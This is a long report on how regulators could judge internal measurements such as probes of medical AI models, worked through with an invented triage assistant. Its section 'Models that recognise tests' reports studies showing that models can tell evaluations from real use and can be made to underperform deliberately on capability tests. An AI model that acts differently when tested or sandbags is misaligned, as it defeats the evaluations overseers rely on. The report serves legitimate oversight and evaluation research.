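Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

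Critics of explainability requirements conclude that people evaluating a medical tool should ask whether it works before asking why. If an opaque model finds more tumours than a simpler one that people can follow, choosing the simpler model means missing more tumours.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between thoroughly testing a model and trying to explain it a false one, since developers can do both. They also question the comparison with drugs, pointing to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because users of a complex device need to know something about how it works to control the ways it can fail. Explanations can also help developers avoid slow and expensive trials, because a developer who finds that a model relies on clinically implausible features can discard it before testing it on patients.

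The aspirin argument also depends on a long record of results in patients, which many AI products lack. It is a good reason to accept an opaque tool that has improved care in trials, but not one that has only passed a benchmark. Aspirin is also the same drug in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or the vendor updates the software.

Philosophers of medicine have debated a more general version of this question. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs two kinds of support: evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present, and evidence of a mechanism that links them. Both are needed because a correlation may come from bias or a third factor, and a known mechanism's effect may be cancelled out by another mechanism. Jeremy Howick objected that doctors have rightly accepted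 many treatments on comparative studies alone, and that accounts of mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. Howick still accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when every link in the chain has good support. Defenders of the proposal answer that it requires good reason to think a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that a large, well-run trial can supply that reason.

For a triage assistant, the causal claim would be that using it gets people with emergencies to hospital sooner. The mechanism runs from the patient's message through the model's computation, the reply and the patient's decision to the journey to hospital. An internal measurement covers only the computation. Even a perfect account of the model wouldn't show whether patients follow its advice, so the Russo–Williamson proposal supports using internal evidence only as one part of a causal case.

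### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models simple enough for people to follow instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasons that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because then nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which. Saliency maps leave out even more. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of evidence that a photo shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

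Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, simple methods often do about as well as neural networks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using only age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to follow as doctors' usual scoring systems.

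A well-known pneumonia study shows how a readable model can help reveal a dangerous error. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the predictions to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the same pattern of care would have made the predictions look correct.

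One response is that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. On this view, the remedy is to define the intended use precisely and test the model for that use. This is correct but incomplete, because somebody had to notice the asthma pattern before anyone knew that the difference between the two questions mattered.

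Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make developers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the stronger rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful products, and that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build. The milder rule would suit a tool that predicts complications from a few dozen recorded values, but it would do little for an assistant that reads patients' messages, because nobody has built an interpretable model that does that job nearly as well.

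Rudin wants models that don't need probes, so a developer who cites Rudin to support a probe on a language model misreads the argument. Rudin does accept that explanations have some use in finding faults. In one study, a neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the opaque one, would have exposed this.

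### Explanations that mislead their users

An explanation can also do harm by making people less careful. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, and two colleagues called current explanation methods a "false hope" for healthcare. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people study a model across many cases but not judge a single one, because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

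The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes evidence from a 2020 talk by Ghassemi. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, yet it influenced their decisions as much as novices'. In another study, people who could see the formula behind a model's answers were less likely to catch its obvious errors. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the false sense of insight that such explanations create "ersatz understanding".

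Heat maps may not point to the right place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a study in which tools that use heat maps did consistently worse than radiologists at spotting disease on X-rays. Some clinics were already using the maps for quality assurance.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with individual explanations mostly concerns images. Highlighting a kidney doesn't show what the model detected there, but a doctor can judge whether a patient's blood sugar and body mass index are sensible reasons for a prediction. The study with the visible formula makes this reply less convincing, because its users were shown clear reasons and still missed the errors. The study also weakens the case for Rudin's readable models, at least where safety depends on users spotting mistakes case by case.

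Explanations could still serve as evidence for a regulator. Ghassemi recommends using them to audit and monitor models. A regulator could refuse to treat an explanation shown to a clinician as a safety feature and still accept the same method's results across thousands of cases as evidence about the model.

### What tests of outputs can miss

Auditors have more time and expertise to examine a model than a clinician with a patient waiting. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that auditors need, at minimum, to be able to give the finished model inputs they choose and observe the outputs. Knowing the training data or the design is not enough, because the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. The paper compares this "black-box" access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

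*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a model's outputs is not enough. A test can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of tests can rule failures out without further assumptions. If an assistant handles 3,000 test emergencies without a mistake, the usual statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That bound holds only for emergencies like the ones in the test, and a language model accepts far more kinds of input than anyone can try.

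An auditor with access to the weights and gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a wrong answer, which is much more efficient than searching blindly. The auditor can also train the model briefly on new examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Both methods use inside access to find a failure, but the evidence is the bad output, which others can reproduce. This is probably the least controversial use of inside access, since nobody has to interpret the activations.

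Casper and colleagues make the bolder claim that internal evidence can show the absence of a failure better than output tests can. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Tests of its outputs can only provide examples in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. The logic is sound, because later layers can't use information that is missing from all the activations they receive. But one classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, since another might find it.

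The reassuring result will also be rare. A triage assistant that reads "I'm on Medicaid" almost certainly represents the patient's insurance internally, and finding that representation with a probe would not show whether it affects the advice. The auditor would learn more by changing the insurance in a few hundred messages and comparing the replies, which requires no access to the model's internals.

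Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to study AI models as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they work together. One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, a failure that ordinary reliability testing had not predicted. Researchers found units inside CLIP that responded both to images and to text, which explained the error and helped them predict similar ones. A sceptic can answer that the label was itself an easy behavioural test, but testers need a reason to try it. If a model that reads X-rays contained units sensitive to printed text, its developer would have a good reason to test it on images with words such as "portable" added and removed.

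Companies object that inside access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface without releasing the weights, or work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They also accept that inside access is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators to trust a system they shouldn't.

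### Models that recognise tests

Tests of outputs are useful only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Konrad and colleagues cite two findings that put this in doubt. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that people can prompt or train language models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

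Neither finding shows that a medical model has behaved differently in a safety test. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, and the models in the second study underperformed because researchers had set them up to. Still, the findings show that models can recognise tests and can be made to underperform on them, and newer models may well be better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at spotting tests. Medical benchmarks may also be easy to spot, because a benchmark case often reads like an exam question, with the patient's age, symptoms and vital signs in neat order, while a real patient may send half a sentence with no punctuation. A model might behave differently on such a benchmark without intending to deceive, simply because it learned in training that exam questions call for careful, textbook answers.

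More testing of the same kind wouldn't show how an assistant performs on cases that don't look like tests. Suppose it catches 95% of emergencies when a case looks like a test and 80% when it doesn't. A larger benchmark of test-like cases would only estimate the 95% more precisely.

An internal measurement might reveal whether a model gives better advice when it treats a case as a test. A researcher could train a probe to detect when the model does this, use steering to weaken that signal, and see whether the advice gets worse. The experiment would need careful controls, because the probe might have learned the format of the cases instead, and steering can damage a model's performance for unrelated reasons.

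An alternative is to use a test that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Shadow deployment on live cases, one of the approaches FDA describes, would do this if the model received exactly what it would receive in ordinary use. But dangerous cases are rare. If 6% of messages contained a hazard, as in the real messages that Basu and colleagues used, a hospital would need about 5,000 messages to observe 300 hazards, and some life-threatening conditions might still not appear. Shadow deployment is also less informative about products that act on their own, because staff have to block or simulate the actions.

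Regulators therefore have the most reason to consider internal evidence for rare, severe failures and for products that act without supervision. If any medical products fall under the exception that Konrad and colleagues concede, they are probably of this kind. A developer can test a tool that reads scans on ordinary scans from real patients, so there is much less reason to worry that the tool will recognise when it is being tested.

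### Alignment plausibility

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a standard under which developers could submit internal measurements as evidence but would not have to. They model it on biological plausibility. A company seeking approval for a health product usually presents results and explains why the product should work. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for instance, might show how the light signal the device reads tracks blood flow. The equivalent for an AI system, alignment plausibility, would be a structured case that its values, training and oversight are consistent with safe and beneficial outcomes, supported by evidence from before and after release.

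Williams and colleagues write mainly about mental health chatbots, and their three levels correspond to the professional codes, training and supervision of human therapists.

- At the level of value specification, the developer writes down the values that should guide the system, in enough clinical detail to settle real cases. A general commitment to being helpful would not tell a chatbot to withhold reassurance that encourages a patient to keep avoiding something.
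- At the level of training, the developer shows that the model has learned those values. This is difficult because developers often use another model to judge the answers and then train a third to imitate its judgments, and each step may drift from what clinicians want.
- At the level of oversight, the developer watches for changes in behaviour and for slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence over several months. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss these.

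The case would cover the whole product, for a defined use, population and set of controls. Williams and colleagues treat it as a safety case, which can argue that a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that people can trust the system even though it could do harm. A therapy chatbot can give harmful replies, and filters don't catch harms that build up over many conversations, so its developer has to argue from trust, which is the hardest of the three arguments to support.

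Developers would not have to use specific metrics. They would choose their evidence and justify the choice, though regulators could set minimum expectations. A probe might support the claim about training, for example by tracking whether the model still distinguishes support from flattery after each round of training. But a developer could also make the whole case from written values, training records and tests of long conversations.

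Williams and colleagues admit that the comparison with biology is uneven. A reviewer can check a claim about blood flow against a mature science, but the measurement methods, benchmarks and interpretability tools for alignment are not yet as mature. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because clear expectations would push developers to build what is missing, and regulators could raise the threshold as the science improved.

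That is a better argument for funding research than for licensing products. Until the tools exist, a reviewer can check that a developer's case is complete and coherent, but will struggle to tell a true account from one that is merely persuasive, as the rationale for high-dose vitamins was. In an example about a fictional therapy product, Williams and colleagues treat the three claims together as enough to trust it, but medicine usually gives plausibility less weight. Regulators are more willing to believe good trial results when the biological rationale is sound, and they question the results harder when it is weak, but the company has to run the trial either way.

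## Defining the claim and the standard of proof

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its triage model "internally recognises emergencies", with an AUROC of 0.98. A reviewer can't judge whether that is good evidence, because the developer hasn't said what it is evidence for. Existing guidelines don't help much. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (Farah, Murris and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven guidelines for assessing medical AI and found performance, interpretability and explainability among the criteria, but no method for measuring them. The developer therefore has to set the standard in the claim itself, and should do so before running the measurement.

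A claim that a reviewer can judge has five parts:

- The property is what the measurement is supposed to measure. "Recognises emergencies" could mean that the activations differ between emergencies and routine cases, or that the assistant tells people to go to hospital.
- The product version includes the model's weights, its instructions, any documents it retrieves, and the probe.
- The population covers whose messages the product reads, in which languages and through which channel.
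- The decision is what someone will do differently because of the result.
- The threshold is the result that would count as success. Anything short of it counts as failure.

The developer's sentence gives only the property, and even that is ambiguous.

### Context of use

FDA already has a way to state what a measurement is for, which it uses when qualifying biomarkers. Biomarkers are measured characteristics of the body, such as blood pressure or the level of a protein in the blood. Once FDA qualifies a biomarker, drug developers can rely on it for one stated purpose in many drug programmes. FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) calls that purpose the context of use and asks for only one per application.

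In FDA's *Context of Use*, a context-of-use statement gives a category of biomarker followed by its use in drug development. One example is a biomarker that helps a company recruit asthma patients who are more likely to respond to a new drug. Another is a biomarker that detects sudden drug-induced kidney damage in male rats. That second statement covers one kind of damage in one sex of one species, so a company would need more evidence to use the same marker in women.

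FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists mistakes that applicants often make. They write a context-of-use statement broad enough for many diseases, propose several uses at once, fail to specify the patient population, or don't show that the biomarker improves on existing tools. A developer offering a probe could easily make all four mistakes. The last matters most here because the existing tool is usually a test of the model's outputs, which is cheaper and easier to understand than a probe.

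The context of use also affects how much proof FDA wants. The agency tolerates more uncertainty when the benefits far outweigh the risks, or when something else limits the harm. For example, a safety biomarker could endanger people in a trial if it failed to predict a toxic reaction, so FDA suggests using it alongside existing safety checks. FDA also suggests starting with a limited use and expanding it as evidence builds up. A developer could likewise use a probe to look for faults during development, and propose it as a live alarm only once it had a track record.

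However, a developer can't ask FDA to qualify a probe through this programme, which covers drug development and excludes tools for clinical decisions. The comparison is also scientifically limited, because a biomarker describes the patient and can keep its meaning from one drug to the next, while a developer has to validate a probe again whenever the model it describes changes.

### Four roles for an internal measurement

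The proof needed also depends on the measurement's role. Four roles are likely in practice, and each requires more proof than the one before.

Internal measurements need the least proof when a developer uses them only to find faults to investigate. For example, a developer might notice that a probe detects an emergency in some messages that received routine advice, and ask a clinician to read those replies. A bad reply is itself proof of a fault, so the probe only has to save time. Even if only one flagged reply in twenty has a real fault, checking them may be better than reading replies at random. But a developer who reports that the product is free of faults because the probe flagged nothing is making a much stronger claim.

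A measurement can also support other evidence. A developer who has tested the assistant's replies might add a probe result to argue that the good performance will carry over to new cases. The developer would have to show that the probe measures the stated property and tracks the replies of the same product version. The probe result should come from cases not used to test the replies, since otherwise it adds little independent support. The developer should also say in advance what result would weaken the argument, because a measurement is evidence only if such a result was possible.

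Using a probe to trigger human review is harder to justify, because the probe runs on live messages and staff act on its results. The developer needs to report sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off, among the patients who will use the product. An AUROC isn't enough, because staff work with one cut-off. The developer also has to show that reviewers have time to read the flagged messages and that they correct the bad replies.

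The most demanding role for an internal measurement is replacing a behavioural or clinical test. For instance, a developer might skip retesting a model's replies after an update because a probe's results had not changed. That would require evidence that the probe predicts the skipped test's result across updates and patient groups not used to fit it. The evidence would have to include updates that made the replies worse, since a probe tested only on good updates may fail to detect such a decline. To replace a clinical test, the measurement would have to serve as a surrogate endpoint and predict patient outcomes.

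### Matching rigour to influence and consequence

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (short for verification and validation), a standard that engineers who simulate medical devices use to decide how much proof a model needs. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the developer first states a question of interest, then a context of use, which here means the model's part in answering that question alongside other evidence. Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. A higher model risk calls for more rigorous proof.

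In a presentation for the FDA, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Pathmanathan (2024) explains that the question should be about the real world, not the model. It should also be narrower than "Is the device safe?". "Which messages should a nurse read before the reply goes out?" meets both requirements, but "Does the model represent emergencies?" is a question about the model.

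FDA's final guidance based on V&V 40 covers models built from physics or other first principles. It excludes stand-alone models learned from data, and therefore probes. But FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs, applies the same ideas to AI and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the influence is low and the risk is medium.

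Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to two uses of a simulation that predicts how metal plates for broken ribs bend under load. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium in both cases, since a failed plate could mean another operation. They rated the simulation's influence as high when it was the only evidence that a design change was harmless, and as medium when it accompanied physical tests of a new shape.

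The grid below follows these examples, with the internal measurement in place of the engineers' model. Its entries show how rigorous the proof should be. The four roles are placed as they would apply to a triage assistant.

| Influence of the measurement | Low consequence: wasted time | Medium consequence: treatable injury | High consequence: serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low (finding faults) | Low to medium | Medium (supporting other evidence) |
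| Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high (triggering human review) |
| High | Medium | Medium to high | High (replacing a test) |

Finding faults is in the first column because it helps to choose which replies to examine next. If the probe is wrong, a clinician wastes an afternoon, provided the ordinary tests still go ahead in full. The other three roles help to judge whether patients with emergencies will get the right advice, and a mistake there could kill someone.

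These placements are matters of judgement. The supporting role is in the top row because thorough tests of the replies would provide most of the evidence, as the batch samples do for the vials. If those tests are limited, the supporting role belongs one row lower. An alarm belongs in the bottom row if it is the only safeguard against a bad reply reaching the patient.

V&V 40 then breaks rigour into factors and grades each one. For the number of physical samples tested, Pathmanathan gives three grades: a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. A developer could grade the testing of a probe in a similar way, by whether it took place at one hospital, at several, or at several that had no part in developing the probe.

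If the proof isn't strong enough, FDA's draft lists five options. The developer can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add data, introduce controls that limit the risk, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the proposed use. For a probe, adding other evidence will often be the most realistic choice. A developer who can't show that a probe can replace a test can run the test and offer the probe as supporting evidence.

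The rib plates also show why it is harder to replace a test with a probe than with a simulation. Park and Lee's model predicted that extra screw holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. They didn't bend a real plate with extra holes to check, though they acknowledge that a physical test would add useful evidence. The physics of bending metal is well understood, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's activations change when its developer updates it.

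### What the proof has to cover

The grid sets the level of proof but not its content. The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests is a useful starting point for the content, and it also applies to software that analyses images of tissue. According to Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, the manufacturer has to show three things:

- Scientific validity means that there is a proven link between the software's output and the patient's condition.
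- Analytical performance means that the software produces its output accurately and reliably across the whole intended use, including different stains, scanners and image quality.
- Clinical performance means that it works in clinical studies where medical experts use it.

Plass and colleagues argue that a manufacturer cannot demonstrate the scientific validity of black-box software, because doing so requires explaining why the software works in general. If they are right, many medical AI products would need some form of explanation to be sold in Europe, but their two examples don't fully support the argument.

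One example is software that measures Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. Pathologists already use the percentage of tumour cells that stain for Ki-67 to judge how a cancer is likely to develop, so the manufacturer can cite existing studies to link the measurement to the disease. Plass and colleagues want the software to mark each cell it counts as positive or negative and calculate the percentage from those marks, so that a pathologist can check the count. This requirement is sensible, but the marks are outputs, and a pathologist could check them even if the network that finds the cells were completely opaque.

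In their other example, an algorithm learned to predict survival from images of bowel cancer without being told what to look for. Experts who studied its results noticed that the high-risk images often showed small groups of tumour cells close to fat. Plass and colleagues say the manufacturer would need independent studies showing that this feature is correlated with survival. But a manufacturer could run the same kind of study on the algorithm's risk score without knowing about the feature. If the score predicted survival in several new groups of patients, that would prove the link between output and condition that they say the regulation requires. A study of the feature alone would also not show how much the algorithm relies on it.

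Researchers can establish the scientific validity of a black box without explaining how it works, but an explanation can make a correlation more believable and easier to test. A risk score might predict survival because it picks up which hospital prepared the slide, and the correlation could then disappear at a new hospital. Once researchers have named the feature behind a score, other laboratories can look for it with their own methods and ask whether it makes biological sense.

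The three-part test needs some adaptation for internal measurements. A diagnostic test measures something about a patient, while a probe measures something about a model, whose output may then affect a patient. That adds a link to the chain, and gives three questions:

- Analytical validity: does the measurement reliably measure the property it claims to measure?
- Behavioural validity: does it predict what the system will output, or does changing what it measures change the output?
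- Clinical validity: does it predict benefit or harm to patients in the context of use?

This report divides the link that the regulation calls scientific validity into behavioural and clinical validity. A measurement can have one kind of validity and lack the next. For example, a probe could detect emergencies perfectly from activations that have no effect on the model's output.

### A claim about a model is not a claim about a product

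Most published measurements come from a bare model, while patients use a product that adds instructions, retrieved documents and filters. For this reason, the FDA plans to evaluate the finished product. A benchmark of Australian clinical rules gives an idea of how large the difference between the model and the product can be.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions on topics such as which medicines the government subsidises, which vaccines it funds and when a patient needs urgent care. Each model answered every question twice, once without the relevant rule and once with it included in the question. Supplying the rule changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points. The models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% without the rule, and every model got at least 90% of the comparable questions right with it. Models failed at least one version of a question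 in 791 cases, and in 684 of these they were wrong without the rule and right with it.

In one question, a practice wants to put genuine patient reviews on its website. The model has to say whether this is legal and give the maximum fine. Only 12 of the 28 models got both parts right unaided, but all 28 did when given the rule. The rule states the fine, so part of the improvement comes from models repeating it.

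Supplying the rule is also a best case, because Epstein gave the models the exact text behind the answer key. A real product might retrieve an old rule or the wrong one. The benchmark itself supplied an old rule for one question, which asks how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken both the answer and the rule from a 2017 article that gave ten years as the minimum, although the national guideline had since reduced it to five. Without the supplied rule, 19 of the 28 models gave the current figure, so a product that retrieved the old article could turn correct answers into wrong ones. Epstein corrected the key and dropped the answers that models had given with the old rule. But one general practitioner wrote the whole answer key, and no independent clinician has reviewed it yet.

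Epstein proposes that regulators treat the model as an ingredient. Australia already restricts some medicines to ingredients on a permitted list, and a regulator could similarly require any model in a clinical product to reach a minimum score on local rules. Epstein says this would not replace evaluating the product, just as a permitted ingredient doesn't make a medicine safe.

The benchmark measured answers, not activations, but the same caution applies to a probe. Adding a rule to the question changes the activations that the probe reads, so a cut-off that worked on the bare model may flag too many or too few messages in the product. The claim should therefore specify everything that could change the reading: the model's weights, its instructions, the source of its documents, the layer and token, the probe's weights, and the cut-off.

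### A worked example

The example from here on is an invented triage assistant. Adults send messages to their general practice through an online portal, and the assistant drafts a reply that advises emergency care, a same-day appointment, a routine appointment or care at home. The developer built it on an open model and can therefore read its activations. A probe reads one layer at the last token of the patient's message and scores how likely the message is to describe an emergency. If the score is above the cut-off and the draft doesn't advise emergency care, an alarm sends the message and the draft to a nurse.

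The developer's full claim is as follows:

> The alarm detects missed emergencies, meaning emergencies for which the assistant's draft reply does not advise emergency care. This claim applies to version 3.2 of the assistant, used by English-speaking adults who message one health system's 12 general practices. A message counts as an emergency if at least two of three physicians, who have seen neither the draft nor the probe score, would send the patient to hospital at once. When the alarm sounds, a nurse reads the message and the draft within ten minutes, before the patient gets a reply. At a cut-off fixed before testing, the alarm flags at least 80% of missed emergencies (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval) and at most 5% of all other messages. It catches more missed emergencies than an ordinary text classifier that raises the same number of alarms. The practices keep all their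 existing safeguards.

The alarm's role is to trigger human review, and a missed heart attack can be fatal, so the required rigour on the grid is medium to high. It would rise to high if the developer used the alarm to justify selling an assistant that misses more emergencies. The internal measurement is compared with a text classifier because a classifier needs no access to the model, so the measurement adds nothing if the classifier works just as well.

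Suppose the practices receive 10,000 messages a month, 200 of them emergencies, and the assistant misses 20. An alarm that just met both limits would catch 16 of the 20. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,980 messages, or 499. The nurses would read 515 flagged messages a month, about 17 a day, and roughly one in 32 would be an emergency the assistant missed. The developer should agree on the 5% limit with the nurses, who know whether they can read that many carefully.

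The 80% limit determines how much testing the developer needs. If the alarm caught 18 of 20 missed emergencies, the confidence interval would start at about 70%, and the claim would fail. If it caught 63 of 70, which is also 90%, the interval would start at about 81% and the claim would pass. Finding 70 missed emergencies would take three and a half months of messages. Physicians might have to read all 35,000 of them, because a missed emergency looks like any other routine case until someone checks.

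The developer also has to keep the limits fixed after seeing the results. Epstein set a pass mark of 90% for the best model on the Australian benchmark, then raised it to 95% after seeing some of the results, and reported the change. The best model's interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was inconclusive under either pass mark. With an interval of 91% to 94%, the same change would have turned a pass into a fail.

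## Checking that the measurement is sound

A probe with a high AUROC may have learned something other than the property its developer intended. The probe in the triage alarm could have learned chance patterns in the training cases, a few telltale words, or the writing style of the practice that supplied most of the emergency cases. Each test of analytical validity rules out one of these explanations, and most of the tests need only activations that the developer has already saved.

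Tayebi Arasteh's study of evidence strength is a good worked example, because he ran most of the tests on the same probes and reported the unfavourable results too. He gathered 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of them had a grade for the strength of their evidence. The grades came from three schemes, two run by American expert panels on prevention and one based on Trialstreamer, an automated database of randomised trials. He also included 395 practices that later trials overturned, graded by how strong their support had seemed before then. He converted all the grades to four levels: high, moderate, low and very low.

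Trialstreamer supplied 19,870 (96%) of the graded claims. He sorted its trials by risk-of-bias score into three bands, labelled moderate, low and very low, so no Trialstreamer claim could be graded high.

The probes reached a median AUROC of 71.8 across the 22 models, with a range of 69.5 to 75.7, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each model's score is the average of four AUROCs, one for distinguishing each grade from the other three.

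### Repeatability

A developer who refits a probe on a different sample of cases should get nearly the same result. The usual check is the bootstrap, in which the developer draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the old one, then refits the probe and tests it again. After a hundred rounds, the developer can report how much the AUROC varied and how many test cases moved across the cut-off. The number of moved cases matters because refitted probes can have the same AUROC but miss different emergencies. For sparse autoencoders and other methods that start from random numbers, the developer should also vary the random seed.

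Tayebi Arasteh's confidence intervals, such as 74.4 to 77.0 for the smallest model, come from resampling the test claims. They measure how much the result depends on which claims were in the test set, but not how much the probe would change with different training claims.

Circuits are harder to repeat. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models on three simple tasks, and repeated each search on 100 resampled datasets. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

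Part of this instability comes from the model. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. The faster approximations that most researchers use often pushed the standard deviation above the average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 89 of them.

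The analyst's settings can matter even more than the sample. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. He varied seven settings, taking every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the sort a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The most common statement, 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

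Mahale measures the disagreement with a flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations and n is the number that gave a particular statement. If six of ten analysts answer "early" and four answer "late", F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. In the experiment F was 0.732. Fixing the most influential choice, the metric for judging circuits, only lowered it to 0.594. Some of the disagreement was about the circuit's size, but even among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time.

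Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large enough share of defensible settings lead to it, which is 80% at the loosest tolerance he considered. His experiment covers one small model and one task, and he has not yet run the second model he planned. Still, the rule would be easy to apply to a probe. The developer would refit the probe at neighbouring layers, with other reasonable statistical settings and other ways of choosing the cut-off, and report how many versions still meet the claim.

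### Shuffled labels

Qwen 2.5 7B produces 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and the triage study by Basu and colleagues had only 400 cases. With so few cases for so many activations, a probe can fit almost any set of labels in training. To check for this, researchers shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the cases, fit the probe again and test it on new cases. The AUROC should fall to about 50. In Tayebi Arasteh's study it fell from 71.8 to a median of 44.8, so chance alone doesn't explain the original result.

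If the AUROC stays well above 50 in the shuffled run, the procedure itself is producing good scores. A common cause is trying every layer and reporting the best one on the same test cases, because the best of 28 meaningless probes can score well by chance. The shuffled run therefore has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

Searching through many numbers causes the same problem on a larger scale. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error with a language model whose weights were random. Some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. A researcher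 who compares dangerous and harmless cases on 16,384 autoencoder entries, each at the usual 5% level, should expect about 819 to pass by chance. Standard corrections exist, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for testing methods designed for screening thousands of neurons.

Shuffling rules out only luck. Any real pattern that goes along with the labels will pass the test, including a trivial one.

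### A baseline that sees only the words

The simplest baseline for a probe is a classifier that doesn't use the model. Tayebi Arasteh used a standard one, TF-IDF, which counts words and short strings of letters and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. It reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the models' activations to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points on average and didn't raise it for any model.

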